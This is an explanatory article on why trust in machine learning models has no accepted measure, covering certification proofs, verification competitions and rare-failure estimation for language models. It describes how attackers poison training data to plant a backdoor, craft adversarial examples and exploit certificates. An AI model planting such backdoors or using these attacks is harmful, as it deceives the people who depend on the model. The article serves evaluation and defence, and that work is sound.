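# Trust in machine learning models: why there is no accepted way to measure, estimate, improve or communicate it

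## What it would take to measure trust in a model

A machine learning model is a computer program that gets its behavior from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such models read traffic signs, flag hospital patients at risk of sepsis, score school essays and write software. People who use, buy or regulate a model want to know how far they can trust it: how often it errs, in which conditions, and how hard an attacker would have to work to make it err. Researchers have built many tools that address parts of this question, including mathematical proofs about a model's outputs, error rates on test data, staged attacks, benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) and questionnaires for users. But neither their own fields nor buyers and regulators accept any one method as a way to measure trust in a model, predict it for new conditions, improve it and communicate it to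 others.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a model when the outcome is uncertain and matters. Trustworthiness is the set of model properties that would justify that trust, such as accuracy, robustness, security and fairness. Reliance is what the person does with the model's output, such as accepting or rejecting its advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), however, note in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* that scholars have applied "trustworthiness" both to a system's objective attributes and to a user's impression of them.

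A model's quality, a person's trust in it and their reliance on it don't always match. Suppose a car has a camera that reads speed limit signs and shows the limits on the dashboard, but misreads one sign in ten, which is poor. If errors are independent, about 12 percent of drivers who check the first twenty signs will see no error (0.9 to the twentieth power), and would then trust a poor model after a fair test. Another driver, whose car has a much better camera, sees it fail on the first day and stops trusting it. When she is lost at night in an unfamiliar town, she still relies on the speed limit it shows.

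Some real people behave like the second driver. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students in computer science as they compared human and AI explanations of electrical engineering problems. The students relied heavily on AI systems despite being skeptical of them, and avoided their teaching assistants, whom they thought well of, for fear of looking incompetent. One student called AI "terrible at math" but said it was the only option at two in the morning. The sample is too small to show how common this pattern is, and the researchers used the students' own accounts of their reliance without watching them study.

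Surveys suggest that using AI without trusting it is fairly common. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 66 percent of people use AI regularly. IT Brief Australia, covering the same survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, reports that 46 percent are willing to trust it. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 20 percent use AI regularly without being willing to trust it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes rising use and falling trust among more than 49,000 software developers. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84 percent of them use or plan to use AI tools, while 46 percent distrust the tools' accuracy and 33 percent trust it. The article also gives 29 percent for trust in accuracy, presumably because the two figures count different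 answers or respondents.

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A driver who obeys every reading from a camera that is right 97 percent of the time will do well, but she is not relying on it appropriately, because she obeys the wrong readings too. Raees and Papangelis treat this as mere compliance, and they found no consensus on how to score appropriate reliance. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, warns that a trust score from a questionnaire, high or low, cannot establish good judgment on its own.

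### Errors, changed conditions and attackers

Suppose the camera's software is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one category from a fixed list. Its developers keep 1,000 labeled photographs of traffic signs out of training, run the model on them, and find that it gets 970 right. The other 30 are misclassifications, meaning the model put the sign in the wrong category. Each one lowers the model's accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, whether the model read a 60 sign as a 50, which delays the driver a little, or read a stop sign as a speed limit, which may kill someone.

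The score also depends on which photographs the developers chose for the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers tested a model on and the data it receives in use. Vanderbilt University's *Final Report* (2020), which documents a US government workshop on AI and cybersecurity, gives a similar example, in which a self-driving car trained in sun, cloud, rain and snow might operate poorly in sleet or hail. Suppose one sign in ten on a mountain route appears through sleet, and the classifier gets only 60 percent of those right. Its accuracy on the route is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 60, or 93.3 percent. Errors rise from 30 per thousand signs to 67, and if no test photograph showed sleet, the developers had no warning.

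Sometimes the flaw that earns a model a high test score also makes it fail in use. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Assessing and Improving AI Trustworthiness* (2021), Katherine Heller of Duke University and Google described models that identify serious skin lesions. Developers typically train them on images of patients who have had surgery, and the models learn to rely heavily on surgical scars. They then have trouble with the patients who matter most, those who need surgery but have not yet had it.

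An attacker is worse than bad weather, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. For the sign classifier, the attacker might want the model to class a stop sign as a speed limit, and be able to put stickers on the sign but not touch the car. What the attacker knows makes a large difference. The workshop participants, in the record from Vanderbilt University, distinguished a "white-box" attacker from a "black-box" attacker. A white-box attacker has complete access to the model's architecture, its parameters (the numbers that training sets) and any defenses. A black-box attacker has no access to the parameters, and the participants considered defense more feasible in this case. The boundary is not fixed, because an outsider who can query the model and study its answers can learn its decision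 logic and, in some cases, its training data.

Attackers can also choose when to attack. After training, an attacker can alter the model's inputs, for instance by adding a small amount of carefully crafted noise to a photograph. If the model gets the altered photograph wrong, researchers call it an adversarial example. An attacker with earlier access can poison the training data. Controlling even a fraction of that data lets the attacker influence the finished model and sometimes plant a backdoor. For example, the attacker might add photographs of stop signs that have a small yellow square on them and are labeled "speed limit." The finished model could then read ordinary stop signs correctly but fail whenever someone adds the square.

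The result of 970 out of 1,000 would not reveal either attack. A model with a backdoor could get that score because no test photograph has a yellow square. The model's robust accuracy, the share of photographs it still gets right under a specified attack that alters the inputs, could be anywhere from zero to 97 percent. It cannot be higher if the attacker can choose to leave a photograph unchanged.

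### Measuring, estimating, improving, communicating

The question "how far can I trust this classifier?" runs together several tasks, and progress on one does not guarantee progress on the others.

Measuring a property means assigning it a value now. If the 1,000 photographs are a random sample of some larger collection, then the classifier's accuracy on that collection most likely lies between about 96 and 98 percent. That is a sound measurement of one property, but trustworthiness comprises several, and combining their values into one requires weights that nobody has found a way to justify. Mehrotra and colleagues write that there is no ground truth for what trustworthiness value should correspond to a given performance or explainability score. The problem arises even within fairness. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania told the National Academies workshop that there are many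 quantitative measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy them all at once. Measuring how much drivers trust the camera is a separate task that requires studying the drivers.

Estimating means predicting the value for inputs, users or attackers that nobody has tested. A haulage company, for example, wants to know the error rate on the mountain route next January. The figure of 93.3 percent came from two invented numbers, the frequency of sleet and the accuracy in sleet, and a real estimate would need evidence for both. At the same workshop, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins University outlined how to do this for medical systems by finding out which changes in the data degrade performance, then estimating the probability of meeting those changes in operation. Weather records can supply such probabilities, but past frequencies are a poor guide to what attackers will do next, because attackers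 adapt to whatever defense they find.

Developers can make the classifier more trustworthy, perhaps by training it on photographs taken in sleet. Or someone can correct the drivers' trust, lowering it in those who obey the display through a hailstorm and raising it in those who switched off a good system. Participants in the 2019 workshop said that over-trust makes operators reluctant to overrule a misbehaving system, while under-trust leads people to abandon an effective one. A change can also raise trust without changing the model. In June 2021 Bill Scherlis of DARPA, the US military's research agency, warned that explanations in natural language can give an appearance of robustness that may not be valid. His remark is in the *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation Workshop Summary* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency.

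Communicating a result means letting another person act on it. A fleet manager who reads "97 percent accurate" cannot decide from that figure whether drivers on the mountain route may stop watching for signs. Nico Economou of the firm H5 told the National Academies workshop that people had a false impression of how well legal document search tools worked because accuracy measures had not been translated into the legal context. The tools' operators typically believed the tools were more accurate than NIST's evaluations found. Sellers also have a reason to communicate badly because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, a company whose customers trust its product too much would lose revenue by telling them so.

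### What other fields ask of a measurement

The laboratory test for blood glucose shows what an accepted measurement requires. The quantity has a definition, the concentration of glucose in the blood. A written procedure lets another technician repeat the test, and the result comes with a stated uncertainty. Chemists have evidence of the test's validity, the extent to which it measures what its users say it measures. Here, that means it responds to glucose and not to other substances. Laboratories that test portions of the same sample report the same value, within the stated uncertainty.

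Chuck Howell of the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US government, told the NIST workshop that avionics engineers must show that the tools they use to develop and test a device are themselves fit for the purpose. He added that the tools people use to investigate why a model produced a particular output often fall short under that kind of scrutiny.

Accuracy on the 1,000 photographs meets much of this standard. It has a definition, anyone with the photographs and the model can repeat the count, and ordinary statistics give the uncertainty. Agreement between laboratories is less certain. A second laboratory that ran the same photographs should also get 970, but one that collected its own, on other roads and with other cameras, would get a different number, and neither would have grounds to call the other wrong. Accuracy clearly fails on validity if someone offers the 97 percent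 as a measure of how trustworthy the classifier is.

Trust and trustworthiness are hard to measure partly because they are constructs, quantities that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from indicators. Psychologists have long worked with constructs, and one of their checks is whether an indicator changes when the construct should. *Beyond AI Literacy* reports such evidence for two trust questionnaires, whose scores changed when experimenters varied a system's trustworthiness. It is harder to say what an indicator of the model's own trustworthiness should track. Engineers can write a reasonable specification for ordinary software and test against it, but Sriram Rajamani of Microsoft Research told the National Academies workshop that it is much more difficult to describe the acceptable outputs for every input when a system is derived from training data. He suggested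 falling back on what he called hygiene conditions, such as requiring that a small change in the input not cause a large change in the output.

Not everyone thinks the glucose test is the right example to follow. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic told the NIST workshop that his company had found many somewhat reliable tests more useful than a few very reliable ones, because testing one system fifty ways gives a chance to characterize it. Another panelist said that new models appear faster than anyone can develop evaluations good enough to reassure the people who depend on them. Both points are reasonable, and the second has become stronger since 2021. Fifty rough results probably describe a model better than one precise number. But a buyer comparing two models, each better on some of the tests, has no agreed way to choose between them, and if the tests are rough enough, she may not know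 which differences are real.

### How the gap came to be stated

A US government workshop on June 4–6, 2019 documented the problem. According to its official page, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Workshop*, the federal subcommittee on Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) organized the event, and two reports followed, a summary on March 2, 2020 and a detailed version on June 2. Participants from defense and intelligence agencies, the Food and Drug Administration, universities and companies such as Google drafted the text in groups of six to eight. The summary, which NITRD introduces in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020), starts with a basic requirement, that AI systems need to be secure, and this "includes understanding what it means for them to 'be secure.'"

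In the detailed report, the participants wrote that people had shown many times that machine learning is vulnerable, but that science-based techniques to predict trustworthiness "are elusive." They called for research to identify measurable properties that define trustworthiness, and observed that AI lacked the common, precise definitions of an adversary that had helped cryptography and network security advance. They acknowledged that some techniques already gave mathematical guarantees about a model's decisions, but these techniques applied almost exclusively to models that learn from labeled examples and usually reduced performance.

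The participants wanted new metrics for trust between people and machines. They proposed "neglect tolerance", on the reasoning that the more willing a person is to ignore the tasks a machine is handling, the more that person trusts it. Neglect tolerance has the advantage of being observable, but it measures reliance, and an overworked operator may well neglect a machine she does not trust.

The National Academies held a workshop on March 3–4, 2021, sponsored by NIST. The planning committee's task was to clarify the concept of trustworthiness by exploring its attributes one at a time, without starting from a definition. Susan Dumais of Microsoft Research concluded that trustworthiness is a human-centered notion that is hard to measure simply. Jeannette Wing accepted that many attributes may be hard to capture in formal metrics, but wanted researchers to develop metrics for as many as they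 could. These were individual views, not consensus findings of the National Academies.

Two speakers seemed to disagree about what to measure. Saria called trustworthiness a vague concept for engineering purposes and wanted to separate people's subjective trust from the engineering question of whether a system behaves as intended. Tad Hirsch of Northeastern University held that trust is not an inherent attribute of technical artifacts at all. In his example of software that scores school essays, trustworthiness matters most when somebody disputes a grade, and then the fairness of teachers and school boards is at issue as well as the algorithm's. Under the definitions given earlier, much of this disagreement disappears, because Saria was talking about the model and Hirsch about people's dealings with it. They did disagree, though, about whether testing the model alone can ever be enough.

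Mehrotra and colleagues searched the 2018 to 2025 proceedings of AIES and FAccT, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI. They screened 235 papers that mention trustworthiness and reviewed 43 in detail. In those papers, some researchers asked users to rate a system on a numerical scale, counted how often people agreed with it, or computed its error statistics. Others held interviews or used documentation that describes a model's data and limits. Mehrotra and colleagues found no consensus on which of these methods is valid, and they identified a "problematic conflation" of measuring trust with measuring trustworthiness. Ratings and agreement counts describe users, while error statistics describe the system, and the theory connecting them is underdeveloped.

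They also report that 34 of the 43 papers did not explicitly provide any verification or validation, meaning evidence, from examination or real use, that the system has the claimed properties. About a third of the papers are normative arguments about what trustworthiness ought to mean, and these may have nothing to validate. But even if all nine papers with some check are empirical, about 20 of the roughly 29 empirical papers have none. The sample also leans toward transparency, which comes up in 21 of the 43 papers, while robustness and security come up in four each and safety in three. A review of computer security conferences would surely find more work on attacks.

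Suppose the carmaker gives the dashboard display a cleaner design and a bolder typeface, and drivers begin to follow it more often. A researcher who measures trustworthiness by how often drivers agree with the system would record an improvement, though the classifier still misreads the same 30 photographs.

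## Mathematical proofs about a model's behavior

The developers' test on 1,000 photographs does not show whether someone could fool the sign classifier by slightly altering one of them. There are too many possible alterations to test them all. A color photograph of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and if each may rise by one brightness step, fall by one or stay the same, there are 3 to the power of 12,288 versions. A proof can cover them all at once. Such a proof, called a certificate, shows that a model's output cannot change for any input within a stated distance of a given one.

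Researchers turned to certificates because other defenses against adversarial examples kept failing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an "arms race" in which each new defense seemed to meet an attack that defeated it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that when a defense survives some attacks, this shows only that those attacks found no adversarial example. A certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, provided they stay within the stated distance.

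Researchers usually measure that distance in one of two ways. The L∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any single color value. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker limited to a given L2 distance can change a few values a lot or many values a little. If color values run from 0 to 1, an L2 distance of 1 allows the attacker to change one value from darkest to brightest, or 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

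### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural network classifier passes its input through layers of arithmetic to compute a score for each category, then chooses the category with the highest score. Interval bound propagation is one way to certify that choice. It replaces each input number with a range and calculates, layer by layer, the range that every later number can take. If the lowest possible score for one category is above the highest possible score for every other category, the network will choose that category for any input within those ranges.

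The ranges come out too wide. Take a toy network with one input, x, between 0.4 and 0.6. Its "stop" score is x + 0.15 and its "speed limit" score is x, so "stop" always wins by 0.15. But the method can't certify this, because it calculates the two ranges without accounting for the fact that both scores depend on the same x, and the ranges, 0.55 to 0.75 and 0.4 to 0.6, overlap. Splitting the input range at 0.5 fixes this. In the lower half, "stop" scores at least 0.55 and "speed limit" at most 0.5. In the upper half, "stop" scores at least 0.65 and "speed limit" at most 0.6.

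A real network can need an enormous number of splits, so the better tools also carry linear formulas through the layers instead of plain ranges, which preserves some of the dependence on the input. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" when the bounds are very loose, but that they work well in practice.

### Randomized smoothing

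Bounding requires access to every layer. Randomized smoothing requires only the ability to run the classifier, and it works by building a new classifier out of the old one. The program makes many copies of a photograph and adds random noise to every color value, drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. It runs the original classifier on all the copies and returns the most common answer. From the counts it then calculates a lower bound, p, on the probability that the original classifier gives this answer for a random noisy copy. If p is above one half, the new classifier's answer cannot change within the L2 radius

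R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean at which a share p of a bell curve lies below. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the answer and another 100,000 to bound p, which kept the chance of a wrong certificate to at most 0.1 percent.

The formula follows from a worst case. Altering the photograph shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the shift does the most damage if all the copies that the classifier labels differently lie in that direction, beyond a flat boundary. In that case, a shift of length d lowers the probability from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. This probability stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

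Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. A shift of 0.5 lowers the 99 percent to 91 percent at worst, and a shift of 1.16 could lower it to 50 percent, at which point the prediction might change. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes them all equally, the guarantee covers changes of up to 1.16 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.003 per value, which is less than one brightness step. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each of their 1,200 values by 0.5 moves the image by 17.3, about fifteen times the certified radius.

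More sampling increases the certified radius only slowly. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius at σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9. A larger σ gives a larger radius, but the original classifier must then classify noisier photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 got 67 percent of unaltered images right, and 49 percent right with a certified radius of at least 0.5. The classifier with σ = 1 got 44 percent right, and 12 percent right with a certified radius of at least 3. Certifying one image took 110 seconds, much too long for a camera in a moving car. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but an attacker can push the vote so close to a tie that the program often declines to answer.

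### What the tools can prove now

Researchers compare bounding tools in a yearly competition. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find a counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) covers 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers the July 2026 competition, which had grown to 11 teams and 24 main benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A tool that two researchers had built in two months with an AI coding agent came second, solving 3,108.

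The 94 percent score depends heavily on the mix of tasks, which the participants proposed and voted for. Nearly a third of the tasks (1,080) came from one benchmark on sentences, whose networks had about 4,000 parameters each. The networks for road signs had 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but only 18 tasks used it. Two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the people who proposed them had cut down the layers to make verification feasible.

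Llama 4 Maverick, a language model described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), has 400 billion parameters, about 2,900 times as many as VGG-16 and more than five million times as many as either of those vision transformers. Text adds another problem, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The sentence benchmark avoids this by having a language model turn each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools then prove that a small classifier gives the same answer for every list whose numbers fall within set ranges. The proof doesn't cover the language model itself or any rewording whose numbers fall outside those ranges.

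Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a tool also finds a certificate. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University contributed six image classifiers to the competition, trained with recent methods that make certificates easier to find. Ladner and colleagues present them as state of the art. All six are seven-layer convolutional networks, two for each setting, and the table lists four of the six. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of tiny images in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200. The permitted change to an image is measured by L∞ distance.

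| Images | Permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The first two rows don't show which network is more robust. If every undecided case were certified, the standard network's certified accuracy would be 72.6 percent and the wide one's 74.6 percent. A buyer who chose the standard network for its higher certified accuracy might only be choosing the one that is easier to analyze.

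The tools make mistakes too. The organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from the winner. Some of these may be faulty counterexamples rather than false proofs, but a user who sees only the tool's verdict cannot tell which. Rounding is a smaller source of doubt. Many tools reason about exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a verdict can be wrong in very close cases. In the long term, the organizers want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

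### From a certificate to trust

Certifying a sign classifier does not guarantee that it reads signs correctly or that nobody can fool it, but a driver could easily think so if the carmaker advertised it as "certified". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security.

Cullen and colleagues object mainly that a certificate guarantees only that an answer is stable, even if it is wrong. A classifier that returned "stop" for every image would earn a certificate for every image. Researchers running a test know the true labels and can count only the correct answers, but a car on the road has no labels to check against. If someone has already put stickers on a stop sign and the camera reads it as a speed limit, the program may certify "speed limit" for every image close to the one it received. Certificates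 can also help attackers by showing them which changes to an image won't alter the answer, so they can search elsewhere. Cullen and colleagues therefore want to restrict certificates to people with trusted access, which would make them hard to use for informing the public.

A certificate is also limited to one kind of change. Rotating an image slightly can alter many color values, so certificates based on L2 or L∞ distance are unlikely to cover it. One competition benchmark covers camera movement, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimeter. A certificate for one photograph also doesn't apply to photographs of other roads. One of the road sign networks in the competition got 96 percent of German signs right, 88 percent of Belgian ones and 82 percent of Chinese ones, and proofs about individual German photographs would not have predicted the drop.

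Finally, making a network certifiable lowers its accuracy. In the table, the standard network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images falls from 83.5 to 57.2 percent as the permitted change grows from 2 to 8 brightness steps. A driver who meets many dirty signs and few attackers would be worse off with the less accurate network.

Defenders of certificates can rightly reply that a narrow guarantee is the only kind that no later attack can overturn. An estimate of robust accuracy from attack experiments can fall whenever someone invents a better attack. The 66 percent in the table is a floor for that network, those images and that permitted change, so it will hold unless the tool had a bug. Cullen and colleagues accept that even a partial guarantee improves security, but they fear that people who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections. They call for research on how the presentation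 of certificates affects what users expect. A certificate is very strong evidence on a small question, and the buyer still has to find out whether attackers will keep to the permitted change.

### Why software is easier to specify

Proofs about ordinary software have recently advanced much faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such work used to take experts years. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report in Russian, describes how Claude turned existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to try to crash it, into mathematical specifications. Claude then wrote proofs that 239 entry points to the libraries would not crash under stated conditions.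 A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs, so people need to trust only Rocq and the specifications, not Claude's reasoning. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes another project, in which engineers and AI agents proved that the messaging app's compiled encryption code matches its specification.

These guarantees also have limits. Anthropic's guarantees cover only single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simulated Linux environment. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, reports that testing a verified version of the compression library zlib revealed a memory error in the software that ran it, which the proof did not cover. Someone must also write the specification first, as Metz explains in *Cyber Defence*. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is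 in the spec* that specification and modeling have become the bottleneck as AI makes proofs easier to produce.

For a sign classifier, it may be impossible to write an exact definition of correct behavior. A programmer can state exactly what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory. Defining "classifies correctly" as exactly would require a rule that gives the right sign for every possible grid of pixels, and anyone who had such a rule would not need to train a model. Researchers instead start from photographs that people have labeled and prove that the model is stable around each one, which is close to the hygiene condition that Sriram Rajamani suggested at the National Academies workshop.

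FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its partners, proves cryptographically that a specific language model generated a specific reply. Help Net Security reports that its developers tested it on the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, so size alone does not prevent proofs about a model. The proof is possible because "these parameters produce this reply" is a precise statement, but it would be equally valid if the reply were false.

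Engineers can write useful specifications for a neural network when its inputs have a clear meaning. The competition includes 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft, and engineers wrote ten properties that the advice should satisfy. Another benchmark is meant to bring similar precision to images. One network generates a picture of a vehicle at a chosen distance, a second estimates the distance from the picture, and the tool must prove that the two distances roughly agree. The proof covers only the generated pictures, so its value for a real camera depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

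### Logics of trustworthiness

Some logicians reason formally about trustworthiness itself. In one logic, a user compares how often a model gives an output with how often it ideally should, and accepts the model if the difference is below a chosen threshold. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) extends this approach to models that developers derive from an earlier one. In the paper's example, a bank trains a second credit-scoring model with different settings on the same data as its first, and retrains the first on data from a local branch. The paper calls both new models copies.

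Their calculus contains statements such as "an applicant with these attributes has a 60 percent probability of getting a loan." They define four relations between a copy and its original: justifiably, equally, weakly and almost trustworthy. The relations differ in how many outputs the copy preserves and how closely. They also study copies of copies, where small differences can add up. If a bank accepts any copy whose loan probabilities stay within two percentage points of the previous version's, the fifth successive copy could be ten points away from the original.

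This is useful to a bank that has already examined one model thoroughly and wants to know how much of that work carries over. But the original's trustworthiness has to be established outside the logic. In the example, the original model performs well but discriminates against some ethnic and marital groups, and a copy with the same outputs would discriminate in the same way.

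## Error estimates from test data and from the model's own confidence

Nobody can write an exact specification for reading traffic signs, so a buyer learns about a classifier's errors mostly from the number it makes in a test. That number is hardest to interpret when the test finds no errors.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the carmaker worries about stop signs being read as speed limits, and the classifier never makes that error on 1,000 photographs of stop signs. If the true error rate is p, the probability of no errors in 1,000 trials is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.3 percent and lower when p is higher. Statisticians therefore use 0.3 percent as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate. For n trials without an error, the bound is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. At a rate of 0.3 percent, the classifier would read about 3,000 of every million stop signs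 as speed limits.

Drug companies use this rule for side effects that nobody saw in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. It warns that the rule can make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is, because 3/n is the highest plausible rate, not the most likely one. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a death before its record is useful evidence of its safety.

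The bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the 1,000 photographs came from ten drives, and all the photographs from one drive succeed or fail together, the test has only ten independent trials and the bound is about 26 percent. The photographs must also come from the conditions the car will meet, and nobody must be choosing inputs to cause errors.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result on a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts should change a buyer's mind. If one model gives harmful output on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, a clean result is about 14 times as likely from the safer model. If the rates are 0.1 and 0.05 percent, it is only 1.3 times as likely. The benchmark therefore provides good evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot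 double the odds in favor of the safer model once the higher rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks are worth having, but that developers should state which rates their tests were large enough to rule out.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

Measuring a very low failure rate by counting failures directly takes too many runs to be practical. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of one tenth of that rate takes about 10 million runs. They found a method that needs fewer runs because language models' failures cluster on certain inputs. They generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures came from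 versions in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Kim and colleagues' method learns which inputs tend to cause failures, samples those more often, and then gives each failure less weight to correct for the extra sampling. If it samples an input 50 times as often as chance would, each failure on that input counts as one fiftieth of a failure. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer runs for the same precision, though in another case the reduction was less than fourfold. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9 percent accurate had failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent, a difference that an ordinary test would miss. But the method needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out the pairs of models and problems that produced too few.

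Another approach is to make the failure more common, measure its rate under those conditions, and use that to calculate the original rate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) studied a language model with extra training in writing secure code. The model's code was supposed to take the same time for every comparison of secret tokens, because varying times can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs usually produced no failures with or without the extra training, so the researchers could not tell from them whether the training had helped.

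The researchers compared the probabilities that the original and trained versions gave to each next word or piece of a word. They then shifted the probabilities away from the trained version, past the original, until failures became frequent. One batch of 1,024 runs had 124 failures. Along this path the logarithm of the failure rate follows roughly a straight line, and researchers can calculate its slope from the probabilities of the failed outputs. The trained model is 5.5 steps back from that batch. If each step back divides the failure rate by five, the rate falls from 12 percent to about 1 in 58,000.

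Thirty-seven of 41 such estimates were within a factor of three of independent direct measurements. The method could estimate rates near 1 in 100,000 with about 1,000 labeled runs and an unlabeled scan that takes little compute. An outside buyer usually cannot use the method because it requires both versions of the model and their full word probabilities.

Related methods differ in which model they sample from. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a less safe variant. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* also uses deliberately unsafe versions, and reports estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and, partway through, shift their effort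 to the unfinished outputs that look most likely to end in failure.

A developer also wants to know how a model will respond to the billions of prompts that users have not yet sent. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast this from a much smaller set of test prompts. For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce an unwanted output, which can be one in a million even if every sampled output is harmless. They then worked out how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. In their statistical model, its logarithm shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 prompts and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. It would then be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000,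 which means the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce the unwanted output about one time in 60.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000. For misuse, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, 86 percent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. However, each forecast relies on the ten highest test scores and assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

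In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They show that this can happen when a test misses a rare, riskier kind of prompt, because the line then describes only the ordinary prompts. If one prompt in a hundred million gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, a test of a million prompts will probably include none, while ten billion uses will include about a hundred.

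Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until the forecast fits its behavior. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the model much less likely to leak the password. But a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. A version of the training without their safeguards cut the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33 but raised the highest probability of a leak from about 11 percent to over 50 percent.

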